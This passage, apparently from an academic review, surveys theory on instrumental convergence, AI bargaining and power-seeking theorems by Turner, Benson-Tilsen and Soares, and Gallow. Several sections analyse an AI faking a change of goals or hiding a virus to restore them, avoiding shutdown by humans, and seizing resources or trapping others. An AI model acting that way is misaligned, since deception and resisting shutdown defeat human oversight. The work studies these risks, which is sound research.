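*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) developed this idea in detail. In one of its examples, an AI promises a woman named Alice a reward for being nice to it. Suppose the AI gains 10 if she is nice and loses 4 if it gives her the reward (the numbers are invented). Both would gain from the deal. But once Alice has been nice, the AI does better by withholding the reward. She knows this, so she is mean, and the AI gets 0. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that it would lose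 more than 4 by breaking its word, she can believe the promise. The AI then gets 10 − 4 = 6, so the change was a good choice by its original goals.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions for such a change. The AI must expect the change to serve its old utility function, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because the AI would do better still by only pretending to change. It might also change sincerely but hide a virus that will later restore its old goals. Once changed, the AI would not want its old goals back, so it would have to spend resources searching itself for viruses its earlier self might have planted.

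The ability to change goals also weakens reputation. An AI can publicly break a promise, then rewrite itself and ask for a fresh start. In the repeated game, suppose its partners forgive it after one round of worthless files. By cheating, it gains 5 − 3 = 2 now and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in the next round. Unless another round is certain, it gains on average by cheating. Partners who know that an AI can rewrite itself should therefore ask it to do so before the deal, and they have reason to suspect it if it refuses.

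Complete honesty is not always worth adopting, though. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. An AI that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers can infer weakness from its silence. If destruction means a loss of 10 and a raid a loss of 2, the honest AI loses 5 on average, while an AI that everyone knows might lie loses 2. If a raid instead means a loss of 6, the honest AI does better.

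Commitments can also be useful without being kind. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that has changed itself to prefer nothing over any share below $80 will probably get $80. If both agents have done this, both get nothing. Miller and colleagues add that an AI might make itself better at blackmail, or unwilling to give in to it. The ability to make commitments is therefore the means that many agents share, and only some of those commitments are cooperative.

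A series of goal changes can also leave an AI with a goal it would have rejected at the start. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives half its weight to clips and half to tacks. They then meet a powerful AI that wants as many tacks and as few clips as possible, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Accepting is worthwhile by their shared goal, because the three of them could make an enormous number of tacks. The paperclip maximizer thus ends up wanting as few paperclips as possible, even though each change looked good by the goal it had at the time. It could have prevented this by refusing, from the first change onwards, any later change that was bad by its original goal, but then its ally would have trusted it less.

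A system with a pending goal has no settled goal to rewrite, but it can still make binding promises. Suppose a port offers the engineers' system a month's use of its computers, which would raise the chance of success at each of four equally likely tasks by 0.1. In return, the system must promise to help the port later, which would lower its chance of success by 0.3 if one particular task comes up. The deal is worth 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.025, so the system should accept. If the promise interfered with two of the tasks, the deal would be worth 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, and the system should refuse. The less a system knows about its future task, the more reason it has to favor narrow promises about particular deals over a general change in its preferences.

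### Unequal strength

Suppose two agents want the same resources. If they fight, each loses 2 and the winner takes 10. If they cooperate, they can produce 12 between them. Let *q* be the stronger agent's chance of winning. It can expect 10*q* − 2 from fighting and 6 from an equal split, so it prefers to fight if *q* is above 0.8.

An unequal split can still satisfy both. Fighting leaves the two agents with 10 − 4 = 6 in total and cooperation with 12, so there are always 6 units to gain from peace. A Nash bargain gives each agent what it could expect from fighting, plus half of that gain:

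| Stronger agent's chance of winning | Fighting: stronger, weaker | Split that follows strength: stronger, weaker |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| **0.8** | 6, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **0.9** | 7, −1 | 10, 2 |
| **1** | 8, −2 | 11, 1 |

Even an agent that is certain to win a fight does better by sharing, but a stronger agent also gets a larger share. Raising its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 increases an agent's share from 6 to 10, a gain of 4, whereas replacing an equal fight with an equal split gains it only 3. Everitt and colleagues observe that when two agents with conflicting goals differ greatly in intelligence, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. A seed AI that expects to bargain therefore has another reason to become more intelligent.

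The weaker agent's position may be worse than the table suggests. When the stronger agent's chance of winning is above 0.8, the weaker one expects less than 0 from fighting, so it would rather hand over the resources. The stronger agent can then get 10 by threatening to fight, which leaves them to bargain over only the 2 extra units they can produce together. Waser's argument from diversity amounts to claiming that this extra amount will always be substantial. If the stronger agent can produce all 12 by itself, it gains nothing by sharing.

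An agent in this position is what Bostrom calls a singleton, which could be a superintelligent AI or a world government. It may still have to coordinate its own parts, which Waser thought could be very difficult for a huge single intelligence. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is by far the strongest agent around to leave its goals unchanged. They mention one reason for it to be careful, which is that it may expect to one day meet equals from elsewhere in the universe, who may judge it by how it treated life on Earth.

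A singleton can arise when one AI outgrows all the others, which requires little ability to cooperate. It can also arise when many agents bind themselves to a common goal so tightly that they act as one, which requires a great deal of that ability. The LessWrong contributor asked whether the AIs in the social contract had merged into a singleton, but left the question open.

Until a seed AI becomes a singleton, its growth can make cooperation harder, because it may not keep its promises once it is stronger. Suppose that an AI and a rival are equally strong today, but that after this year the AI would have a 0.9 chance of winning a fight. They are competing for five years of resources, worth 10 a year to the winner of a fight or 12 a year in total if the two cooperate. Fighting uses up 2 of the rival's resources. If the rival fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 50 − 2 = 23. If it waits, the AI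 can give it at most 12 this year. After that, the rival could expect only 0.1 × 40 − 2 = 2 from fighting over the remaining four years, so the AI would not need to offer it more than 2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 14 to the rival, so it should attack now.

Both sides lose by this, since each would get 30 instead of 23 if the AI could bind itself to an equal split for all five years. The AI means no harm today, but it cannot credibly promise how it will act when it is stronger. Humans deciding whether to switch off a seed AI are in much the same position as the rival. The faster an AI expects to improve, the more it needs a way to bind its later versions while others can still stop it, whether by readable code or by a verifiable change of goals.

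Miller and colleagues imagine intense competition among many AIs with the same technology, each of which will die if it falls slightly behind. An AI that gives more weight to influencing potential partners gets more resources, so every AI that wants to survive must give up almost everything else it cares about. All of them would prefer to agree on a limit, but each could secretly exceed it, and the result depends on the assumption that they fail to coordinate. Competition also need not produce a population of loyal partners. If aggressive AIs do well against passive ones but badly against each other, a mixture of the two can persist.

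### What cooperative ability consists of

Dafoe and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, divide the abilities that agents need for cooperation into four groups:

- *Understanding*: predicting what others will do, and working out what they believe and want.
- *Communication*: sharing information in a way that others can understand and have reason to believe.
- *Commitment*: making promises or threats that others find credible.
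- *Institutions*: creating or using shared rules, such as contracts, markets and courts, that make cooperation easier.

In the fishing dispute, a mediator would need to understand how much each country cares about jobs compared with the size of its catch. It would have to explain its estimates of the fish stocks and persuade both sides to trust them. Each country would have to commit to a quota, and inspectors could check the boats. A failure in any of these could prevent a deal that both countries want.

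Dafoe and colleagues recognized that all four abilities can also serve other purposes. An agent that knows what its partner believes can choose the lie that the partner is most likely to accept. An agent that can credibly promise to reward Alice can also coerce her by credibly threatening to punish her. Two ports that are good at communicating and enforcing agreements can collude to fix their prices, which is real cooperation between the ports at the expense of the shipping companies.

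Designers cannot easily teach only the useful half of these skills. Even beneficial institutions involve some coercion, since a court needs the power to punish people who break contracts. A negotiator who could not imagine how to deceive anyone would also be bad at noticing when others deceived her.

This makes cooperative ability more attractive to a system that does not know its task. In the earlier example with four possible tasks, cooperative ability gave the engineers' system only a 0.2 chance of winning the prize that its rivals also wanted. If the same skills help it predict and outmanoeuvre those rivals, that chance might rise to 0.5. The average over the four tasks then rises from 0.5 to (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.9)/4 = 0.575, which is better than the special tool's 0.55 but below the 0.625 for general reasoning. However, part of the improvement comes from being better at defeating others,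 and that part gives the system's future partners no more reason to trust it.

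## Theorems about agents with random goals, 2015–2022

Omohundro and Bostrom had argued mostly from examples that agents with very different goals would gather resources and keep themselves running. Later, a few researchers tried to prove this by describing small mathematical worlds and working out what an agent in them would do for most of the goals it might have.

### Why an agent uses what it does not care about

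In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) started with a universe divided into regions, two of which could be a laboratory and a mine. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region and divides a pool of resources among the regions. These resources determine which actions it can take. For example, it cannot run an experiment without electricity. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it gets for the final state of each region.

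Suppose the agent cares about the laboratory and is *indifferent* to the mine, meaning that it gets the same utility from the mine whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it produces resources and gives back whatever it borrows, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them. They showed that if a cheap lunch in the mine would let the agent achieve more in the laboratory than it could without anything from the mine, then every optimal strategy still takes resources from the mine.

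In the proof, a strategy that takes nothing from the mine gets at most *u* from the laboratory, plus a fixed amount from the mine. A strategy that includes the cheap lunch gets more than *u*, plus the same fixed amount, so taking nothing cannot be optimal.

The result also covers an agent that cares a little about the mine. Suppose it can achieve a utility of 10 in the laboratory without the mine's resources and 13 with them. If the best and worst states of the mine differ by 2, the agent will still take the resources, because 13 is more than 10 + 2. If they differ by 4, the theorem does not determine what the agent will do.

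Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated this with a toy universe made of cells that contain a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn a cell, which yields a unit of energy and permanently ruins the cell, or use a unit of energy to flip a cell. Suppose one region, the laboratory, has four cells, all at 0, and the agent wants as many 1s there as possible. If it can't use another region, the mine, it has to burn two laboratory cells to flip the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns four cells in the mine instead, it can flip all four laboratory cells and end with four 1s. An agent that also wanted 1s in the mine would still flip or burn nearly every 0 there.

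These results assume that the agent knows exactly what each action will do and finds the best possible strategy. They also assume that regions affect each other only through the pool of resources, and that the agent stands outside the universe, so nothing that happens there can damage it or make it smarter. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admitted that their theorems would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are still useful because they state the conditions under which the argument holds. The resources must allow the agent to do something better, and this must be worth more than what the agent loses by taking them.

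The theorems hold for any single utility function that meets their conditions, without assuming a distribution over goals, so they suit an agent whose goal is hidden. Part of the reasoning also works for an agent whose goal is pending. Extra resources enlarge the set of strategies the agent can choose from, as an extra dish enlarges one of Kreps's menus, and they cannot make the agent worse off if it gives up nothing to get them.

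In this model, other agents are only part of the region where they live. The agent predicts how they will respond, and trading with them is one way to get resources from that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that the agent will trade as long as trading brings it more than taking the resources by force. They thought Waser's argument for cooperation was reasonable for a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But the model does not show that the agent would try to get better at cooperating, because the agent already predicts and plans perfectly and has no negotiating skill left to learn.

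### One outcome against two

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used a standard model called a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones. Each state also has a reward, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step it is delayed. A *policy* assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy gives the largest possible total of discounted reward. Turner and colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most possible choices of rewards.

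In a small example, an agent can go left to outcome *a*, or right to a fork where it chooses between outcomes *b* and *c*. It stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches. The agent cares about its average reward in the long run, so the steps on the way do not matter. The rewards of *a*, *b* and *c* are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

Going right is optimal when the highest of the three rewards is at *b* or *c*. Each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that going right is optimal is 2/3.

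Now compare the average rewards. At *a*, the average is 1/2. At the fork, the agent can take the larger of two draws. The chance that both are below *x* is *x*², so the larger one averages

∫ (1 − *x*²) d*x* = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3,

with the integral running from 0 to 1.

Turner and colleagues used this kind of average to define the *power* of a state *s*:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

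V is the largest total of discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and E averages over the goal distribution. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward of the starting state, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. The power of *a* is 1/2 and the power of the fork is 2/3. Unlike empowerment, this measure counts options only to the extent that they help achieve possible goals.

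If the agent's goal is hidden, the agent knows the three rewards but an observer doesn't, and the observer can expect it to go right two times out of three. If the goal is pending, keeping options open helps the agent only if it learns the rewards before it has to choose. An agent that will learn them when it reaches the fork always goes right, because the average reward is 2/3 if it does and 1/2 if it doesn't. But if it will learn them only after committing to *b* or *c*, every outcome has an expected reward of 1/2, and it has no reason to prefer the fork.

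A different goal distribution can reverse the result. If the reward of *a* is the highest of four draws, while *b* and *c* get one draw each, then *a* has the highest of the six draws with probability 4/6. Going left is therefore optimal with probability 2/3. The average reward is 4/5 at *a* and 2/3 at the fork, so an agent with a pending goal should always go left.

### Counting shuffled rewards

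Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on one particular goal distribution, so they took an arbitrary set of rewards and shuffled it among the states.

If the rewards are 9, 5 and 2, there are six ways to assign them to *a*, *b* and *c*. Going left is optimal in the two where *a* gets the 9, and going right is optimal in the other four. The same holds for any three different numbers, because whenever *a* has the highest reward, swapping its reward with *b*'s makes going right optimal. The set of all these assignments is called an *orbit*.

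The general theorem replaces *b* and *c* with a set *D* of long-run patterns, such as staying in one state forever or going round a loop, and replaces *a* with another set *D*′. Suppose *D* contains a copy of *D*′, meaning that swapping some states turns every pattern in *D*′ into a pattern in *D*. Suppose also that the two sets share no states with any other pattern worth choosing. Then

P(*D*) ≥ P(*D*′) for most goal distributions,

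where P(*D*) is the probability that a pattern in *D* gives the highest average reward. "Most" has an exact meaning here. In every orbit, the shuffled versions for which P(*D*) is larger are at least as numerous as those for which P(*D*′) is larger. If *D* also contains a useful pattern that is not part of the copy, as *c* is in the small example, the reverse statement is false.

A related result compares the power an agent has in two states, A and B. If the agent can do everything from A that it can do from B, once the states are relabelled, then it has at least as much power in A for most goal distributions. This result is more relevant to a system with a pending goal, which has to choose a position before it knows its rewards.

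The theorem still holds when *a* gets four draws. Shuffling that distribution gives three versions, which favour *a*, *b* or *c*, and going right is better in two of them. But the engineers have only one goal distribution, and it may be the one that favours *a*. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward. The theorem gives a count of possible goals, and turning that count into a prediction requires knowing something about how people choose goals for their machines.

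The theorems also apply to shutdown. Turner and colleagues considered the video game Pac-Man with its scoring removed. In one position, going left kills the player and ends the game permanently, while going any other way leaves thousands of long-run patterns within reach. For most rewards, then, an agent that maximizes its average reward will avoid dying at once. If death leads to a single final state, survival can lead to 999 others, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that survival is optimal is 99.9%. As Omohundro had argued for his chess robot, the agent does not need to fear death to avoid it.

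However, the action that leads to more power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most rewards. An agent that knows its goal will often skip the detour, like Gallow's robot that fetches the milk. An agent that is still waiting for its goal has more reason to take the detour, because it is concerned with the average over the goals it might receive.

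Turner and colleagues' theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the whole state. The researchers did not claim to have proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence in arguments that AI would seek power.

### Agents that do not choose the best option

Real systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a condition weaker than optimality. They considered any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function or a number, and produces an outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a larger set B if changing the parameter can switch its outcome from one in A to one in B. They proved that a retargetable procedure produces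 an outcome in B for most parameter settings.

One of the paper's examples is a procedure that takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It has no goal and makes no calculation, but it still chooses B for five of the six numbers. The theorem does not apply to a "stubborn" procedure that always chooses A, because changing its parameter cannot retarget it.

This requires little intelligence, as in the small example with three outcomes. An agent ends up at *b* or *c* with probability 2/3 whether it always picks the best outcome, picks one uniformly at random, or always picks the worst. The three agents differ only in their average rewards, which are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 respectively.

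Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents this work as a step from optimal policies to learned, real-world ones. There is still a gap between a training reward and what the trained system does. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimize reward, and treats this as a reason for caution about applying the theorems to them. On his website, Turner now warns readers of a related post that it is a misconception to think a reward function specifies a goal. He compares rewards to a learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the system. The later theorem can still apply, because it requires only that changing a parameter changes the outcome in the right way, but someone has to check that this holds for a given training method.

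For the engineers' system, the natural parameter is the task they will assign. Once they name it, a good system is highly retargetable, since it will design a drug or run a port as they ask. But during the month before that, the system does not know the task, so its choice of preparation cannot vary with the task and is as fixed as the stubborn procedure's. The theorem about retargeting therefore gives no reason to expect the system to prefer general skills to chemistry. Only the comparison of averages gives such a reason, and it depends on the goal distribution.

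### Power when others are playing

The work described so far either considers a single agent or treats other agents as part of its environment. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner mentored, Stavrianos extended the definition of power to several players. A player's power is the best reward it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if the other players kept their current strategies.

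Stavrianos proved that in a *constant-sum* game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' power adds up to at least that total. It equals the total only when every player is already making the best response to the others (a Nash equilibrium).

For example, in a game where two players each show heads or tails, one wins $10 if the coins match and the other wins $10 if they don't. If both always show heads, the first player can win $10 by continuing to show heads, and the second could win $10 by switching to tails, so their power adds up to 20, although there is only $10 to win. If both choose at random, neither can expect to win more than $5 whatever it does, and their power adds up to 10. The extra 10 in the first case comes from the second player's mistake, which the first player can exploit and the second can correct.

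A commenter on the post found this rather obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves the others less room. Turner replied that he had not believed the theorem at first, because he had expected the players' power to always add up to a constant. Stavrianos drew from it the more general principle that one player tends to gain power at another's expense, and suggested that power becomes scarcer as agents become more advanced and stop making mistakes.

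Constant-sum games leave no room for cooperation. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats them as one limiting case and games in which all players have identical rewards as the other, with power scarce only in the first. Most negotiations fall somewhere between the two.

The prisoner's dilemma between the two firms is one of these mixed cases. Without a contract, both firms defect and each has a power of 1. Under the contract that fines defectors, both cooperate and each has a power of 3, so both gain power by giving up the chance to defect without a fine. Power is not always scarce outside constant-sum games, and the ability to make binding agreements can increase it. The published theorem does not cover this case.

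### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, measured how the power of two agents is related when their goals have nothing to do with each other. One agent represented a human and the other an AI that learns much faster. Both moved around a 31-cell maze.

Harris and Suo drew a separate set of random rewards for each agent. They first trained the human agent while the AI was not yet pursuing anything, then froze the human's behaviour and trained the AI against it. They repeated this for many pairs of rewards and calculated each agent's power for all 31 × 31 = 961 combinations of positions. They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' power across these combinations. A correlation of −1 would mean that one agent's power decreased linearly as the other's increased, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

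They varied how far ahead the agents looked, and whether the two could occupy the same cell:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted (γ = 0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted (γ = 0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative every time. For example, when the short-sighted agents could share a cell, the human agent had a power of 0.680 in one position while the AI was in a corridor. The human's power fell to 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where it had more options.

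Blocking had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. When short-sighted agents could block each other, both had less power if they were side by side, which gave them a common interest in staying apart and made the correlation less negative. Among far-sighted agents, the AI had the most power when it was positioned to trap the human in a dead end. Harris and Suo noticed informally that this advantage appeared quite suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9.

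In this experiment, agents with unrelated goals conflict even when they can pass through each other, because each agent's reward depends on where both of them are. The human might do best with the AI in the north of the maze, while the AI does best in the south. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, and they could share cells, the correlation would be exactly zero. "Unrelated" goals here are therefore goals about the same things, chosen independently. They differ from the goals of two countries that fish in separate lakes, which are also unrelated but give the countries little to fight over.

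A smaller experiment in the same series used a nine-cell grid to test how similar the goals had to be to remove the conflict. With unrelated rewards, the correlation in power was about −0.5. It rose to zero when the correlation between the rewards reached about 0.2, and to 1 when the rewards were identical. These figures depend on the layout of the grid and on how the researchers mixed identical and unrelated rewards.

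Neither agent could send a message or make a promise. The human agent's behaviour was frozen, so it could not adapt to the AI. The experiments show that agents with independent goals can value positions differently enough to compete, but they do not test whether such agents would make a deal if they could. A negative correlation does not rule out a deal, because unless the two agents' interests are exactly opposed, there may be positions that both prefer to their present ones.

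### The missing cost of thinking

None of the main theorems shows that an agent would improve its own intelligence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and Turner and colleagues, assume that the agent already acts optimally, so better reasoning could not bring it more reward. Turner and Tadepalli drop this assumption, but their result applies equally to a clever agent and to one that chooses at random. Stavrianos's definition of power already assumes that a player makes its best response to the others, so playing better does not increase the player's own power and can only reduce theirs.

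Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their model could represent "intelligence enhancement" only crudely, for instance by letting an agent act only once every hundred turns until it acquired the resources to act more often. They suggested that future research model agents with limited reasoning, which they hoped would reveal further shared goals, such as acquiring computing power or becoming more rational.

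In an appendix, Turner and colleagues point out that it would be strange to say you have the power to win the lottery just because you could choose the winning ticket. They therefore define power for an agent with limited knowledge by replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows.

In their example, an agent chooses between two rooms. The left room leads to two outcomes, both easy to reach. The right room leads to three outcomes, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are again uniform from 0 to 1, the best of *n* outcomes averages *n*/(*n* + 1). The agent's power at the start then grows with its knowledge:

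- An agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2.
- An agent that knows how to reach the three easy outcomes has a power of 3/4.
- An agent that knows how to reach all five has a power of 5/6.

Knowledge also changes which room is better, so a less intelligent agent can be right to avoid a place that would suit a more intelligent one. For the agent that knows only the easy outcomes, the left room has a power of 2/3 and the right room 1/2. For the fully informed agent, the left room still has 2/3, but the right room has 3/4.

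This is the clearest formal support in this work for the claim that intelligence is useful for many goals. It does not show that intelligence should come first, because the agent in the example improves its policy without giving anything up and has nothing else to do with its time. Returns in the example also diminish sharply. The first improvement adds 1/4 to the agent's power and the second adds only 1/12. With 99 outcomes within reach, one more would add about 0.0001. Other goal distributions could make rare outcomes much more valuable, but then the case for more intelligence would depend on choosing such a distribution.

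Suppose the agent knows the three easy outcomes and could find the other two by studying for *k* steps, during which it earns nothing. It should study if γᵏ × 5/6 is more than 3/4, which means γᵏ must be above 0.9. It should therefore study for at most 10 steps if γ is 0.99, and at most 105 if γ is 0.999. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, as in the theorem about long-run patterns, no finite period of study lowers that average. That assumption makes every kind of preparation look better than it would to an agent with a deadline.

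The original theorems don't address how an agent would discover a way to improve itself, because they describe optimal policies, which by definition already include the right rewrite of the agent's code and everything worth doing afterward. A real seed AI would have to discover which rewrite works, using the limited intelligence it is trying to improve. One could try to apply the theorems to the rewrite itself by treating it as an action that leads to a state with more options. If the agent could still do everything it could do before, the rewrite would increase its power for most goal distributions.

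Suppose that, instead of studying, the agent could spend the same number of steps negotiating with a partner who can open up three new outcomes. It would then have six outcomes available and a power of 6/7, or about 0.857, compared with 5/6, or about 0.833, from studying. If the partner keeps the agreement with probability *q* and otherwise provides nothing, negotiating gives an expected power of 3/4 + *q* × (6/7 − 3/4). This exceeds 5/6 when *q* is above 7/9, or about 78%. The agent should therefore cooperate first if it can find a reliable enough partner or hold an unreliable one to the agreement. Otherwise it should study first.

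## Objections to the convergence arguments, 2023–2026

The theorems about random goals turn a claim about intelligent agents into a count of the goals they might have. From 2023 on, several philosophers asked whether the count was right and what we could infer from it about an actual machine. Most were responding to the argument that AI would seek power over humanity. They wrote little about cooperation, but much of what they said also applies to it.

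### Desires drawn at random

Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He gave each possible outcome a number for how well it would satisfy her, drawn at random under three conditions. All outcomes get the same number on average. Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it. Knowing how much Sia likes some outcomes doesn't help us predict how much she likes the rest.

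If Sia, a hypothetical AI with randomly chosen desires, has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is "become more intelligent" and the other is "count blades of grass". With more than two options, or a series of choices, the odds can differ, and Gallow found three biases.

One is towards options that leave less to chance. Let P(W) be the probability that an option leads to outcome W. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, our uncertainty about how much Sia will value the option is proportional to

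√(Σ P(W)²).

If the utility of each outcome is drawn independently at random with a standard deviation of 1, the expected utility of an option with two equally likely outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The larger an option's standard deviation, the more often it will be the best available, and also the worst. Suppose a self-improving AI can spend a month on chemistry or logistics, each with one known result, or on general self-improvement, which has two equally likely results. General self-improvement then has about a 30% chance of being the best of the three, and the others have about 35% each. If it has ten equally likely results, its chance falls to about 26%. Gallow proved that with three options this chance cannot fall below 25%.

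Gallow suspected that self-improvement leaves more to chance, since Sia cannot foresee what a more intelligent version of herself would choose. If so, the bias against leaving things to chance slightly disfavors self-improvement.

Another bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between prizes A and B, or let someone change them so that she is certain to choose B. She may care about the change itself, so the possible endings are A with her old desires, B with her old desires, and B with new ones. If the values she places on these endings all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite, and she will keep her desires with a probability of 2/3. In a discussion of the draft, Gallow added that this bias gives her no reason to stay alive, because if she dies, she has not kept her desires, but nobody has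 changed them either.

The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize is her favourite in one case out of ten, so in the other nine she will wait on the first day. This bias does not always favour staying alive, as Gallow shows with a counterexample. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option and all the others begin with roulette, so the bias favours roulette.

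The three biases do not include self-improvement, and they give cooperation mixed support. A contract makes a partner more predictable, which favours signing one, but it also removes some of Sia's later choices. However, Gallow points out that Sia may face more decisions in a world with other deliberating agents than in an empty one. These effects may all be slight, since an option counts as favoured if it does any better than chance.

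Sia, the agent in Gallow's argument, knows her goal, though we do not. If she had yet to learn it, her bias towards predictable acts would disappear, because every outcome would have the same average value. Extra choices would help her only if she learned her desires before making them, as at the fork in Turner and colleagues' small example. Under Gallow's assumptions, a system that does not yet know its goal therefore has a reason to improve itself only if doing so will give it better choices once it learns the goal.

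### Whether the best plans begin with self-improvement

A commenter on Gallow's draft thought the draft missed the point of instrumental convergence. He imagined a world described by a thousand numbers, which an agent can adjust slightly at each of a million steps. If the agent spends the first step improving its technology, every later adjustment can be ten times as large. Given any two complete sequences of actions, a random agent may be equally likely to prefer either one, but nearly all of the best sequences could still begin with "improve technology". Similarly, everyone in a country may be equally likely to win its lottery, but the winner will probably come from a big city.

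Gallow replied that he did not know what would happen in this world, because plans that begin with more power may be more numerous, which favours them, but also less predictable, which counts against them. The commenter answered that improvement would still be an advantage if the number of actions stayed the same and everything were predictable, so that neither bias applied.

A smaller, invented example shows what they disagree about. An AI can choose whether to train for a day before following one of three recipes. All three recipes produce grey sludge if it doesn't train. If it does, one still produces sludge, but the other two produce a dye and a drug.

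- If the AI cares only about the product, and is equally likely to want any of the three most, it needs training in two cases out of three. In the third case, training does no harm.
- If the AI has a separate, independent desire about each of the six possible histories, including whether it trained and which recipe it followed, its favourite history is as likely to begin without training as with it.

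Gallow's third condition leads to the second result. Another reader objected that real agents value similar outcomes similarly, which would push them towards the first result. This seems right for the engineers' system, because the engineers will judge it by whether the drug works and will hardly care which recipe it used. But Gallow's approach allows for an agent that minds the day spent on training, as his milk-fetching robot would.

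### Promoting a goal, compared with what

The disagreement so far is about which goals to count. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it takes for an action to "promote" a goal in the first place.

The obvious answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but it is surprisingly hard to say more likely than what. Suppose we compare the chance of success after the action with the chance just before it. Sharadin describes an academic named Artie who wants tenure. There is an 88% chance that he will publish regularly, a 10% chance that he will publish now and then, and a 2% chance that he will never publish. His chances of tenure are 95%, 75% and 0.1% respectively, so before he decides, his overall chance is

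0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911.

If he then publishes occasionally, his chance of tenure falls from 91% to 75%. On this account, occasional publishing works against tenure, which is absurd given that he might never have published at all.

Sharadin prefers that a claim about what promotes a goal name the alternative. Publishing now and then promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons for action also depend on the alternative. Almost whatever a man named Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This is a reason to fear Brett only if those are likely to be his only two choices.

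Gathering an extreme amount of resources rather than none would help an AI with almost any goal, but few agents will have only those two options. Gathering an extreme amount rather than a moderate amount is more worrying, but it would not help with many goals. A million dollars is no better than one dollar for buying a stick of gum. Vast resources may help with an open-ended goal, such as calculating digits of pi, but Sharadin distinguishes having them from pursuing them. Pursuing them is harder and can fail in more disastrous ways.

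It is safe to say that "self-improvement promotes almost any goal" only if the AI would otherwise be idle. If it could spend a month on chemistry instead, whether self-improvement is better depends on the task. Similarly, being able to negotiate is better for most goals than not being able to, but whether it is better than being able to take things by force depends on how strong the other side is.

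The objection is weaker for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal, because such an agent can have reason to seek a means that helps with only a few of its possible goals. Suppose it has a 99% chance of needing to buy gum, which costs a dollar, and a 1% chance of needing to buy a port, which costs a million dollars. Having the million instead of the dollar raises its chance of success from 0.99 to 1. It should therefore prefer the million, as long as getting it lowers the chance of success by less than 0.01 in other ways.

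A rival theory holds that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like what the goal describes. If an agent wants to count all the sand on a beach, counting another grain promotes that goal, but getting richer does not, and presumably neither does getting smarter. But the theory also implies that buying a plane ticket does not promote your goal of visiting your sister. Sharadin notes that defenders of the theory usually combine it with one about probability, which brings back the question of what to compare.

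Sharadin also points out that philosophers used convergent reasons long before Bostrom, and usually drew happier conclusions from them. On a common reading, Kant argued that people with limited bodies and minds will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, so they all have reason to want a world in which people help each other. Rawls imagined people negotiating principles of justice without knowing their place in society or their aims. He thought they would all want certain "primary goods" that are useful for any plan of life.

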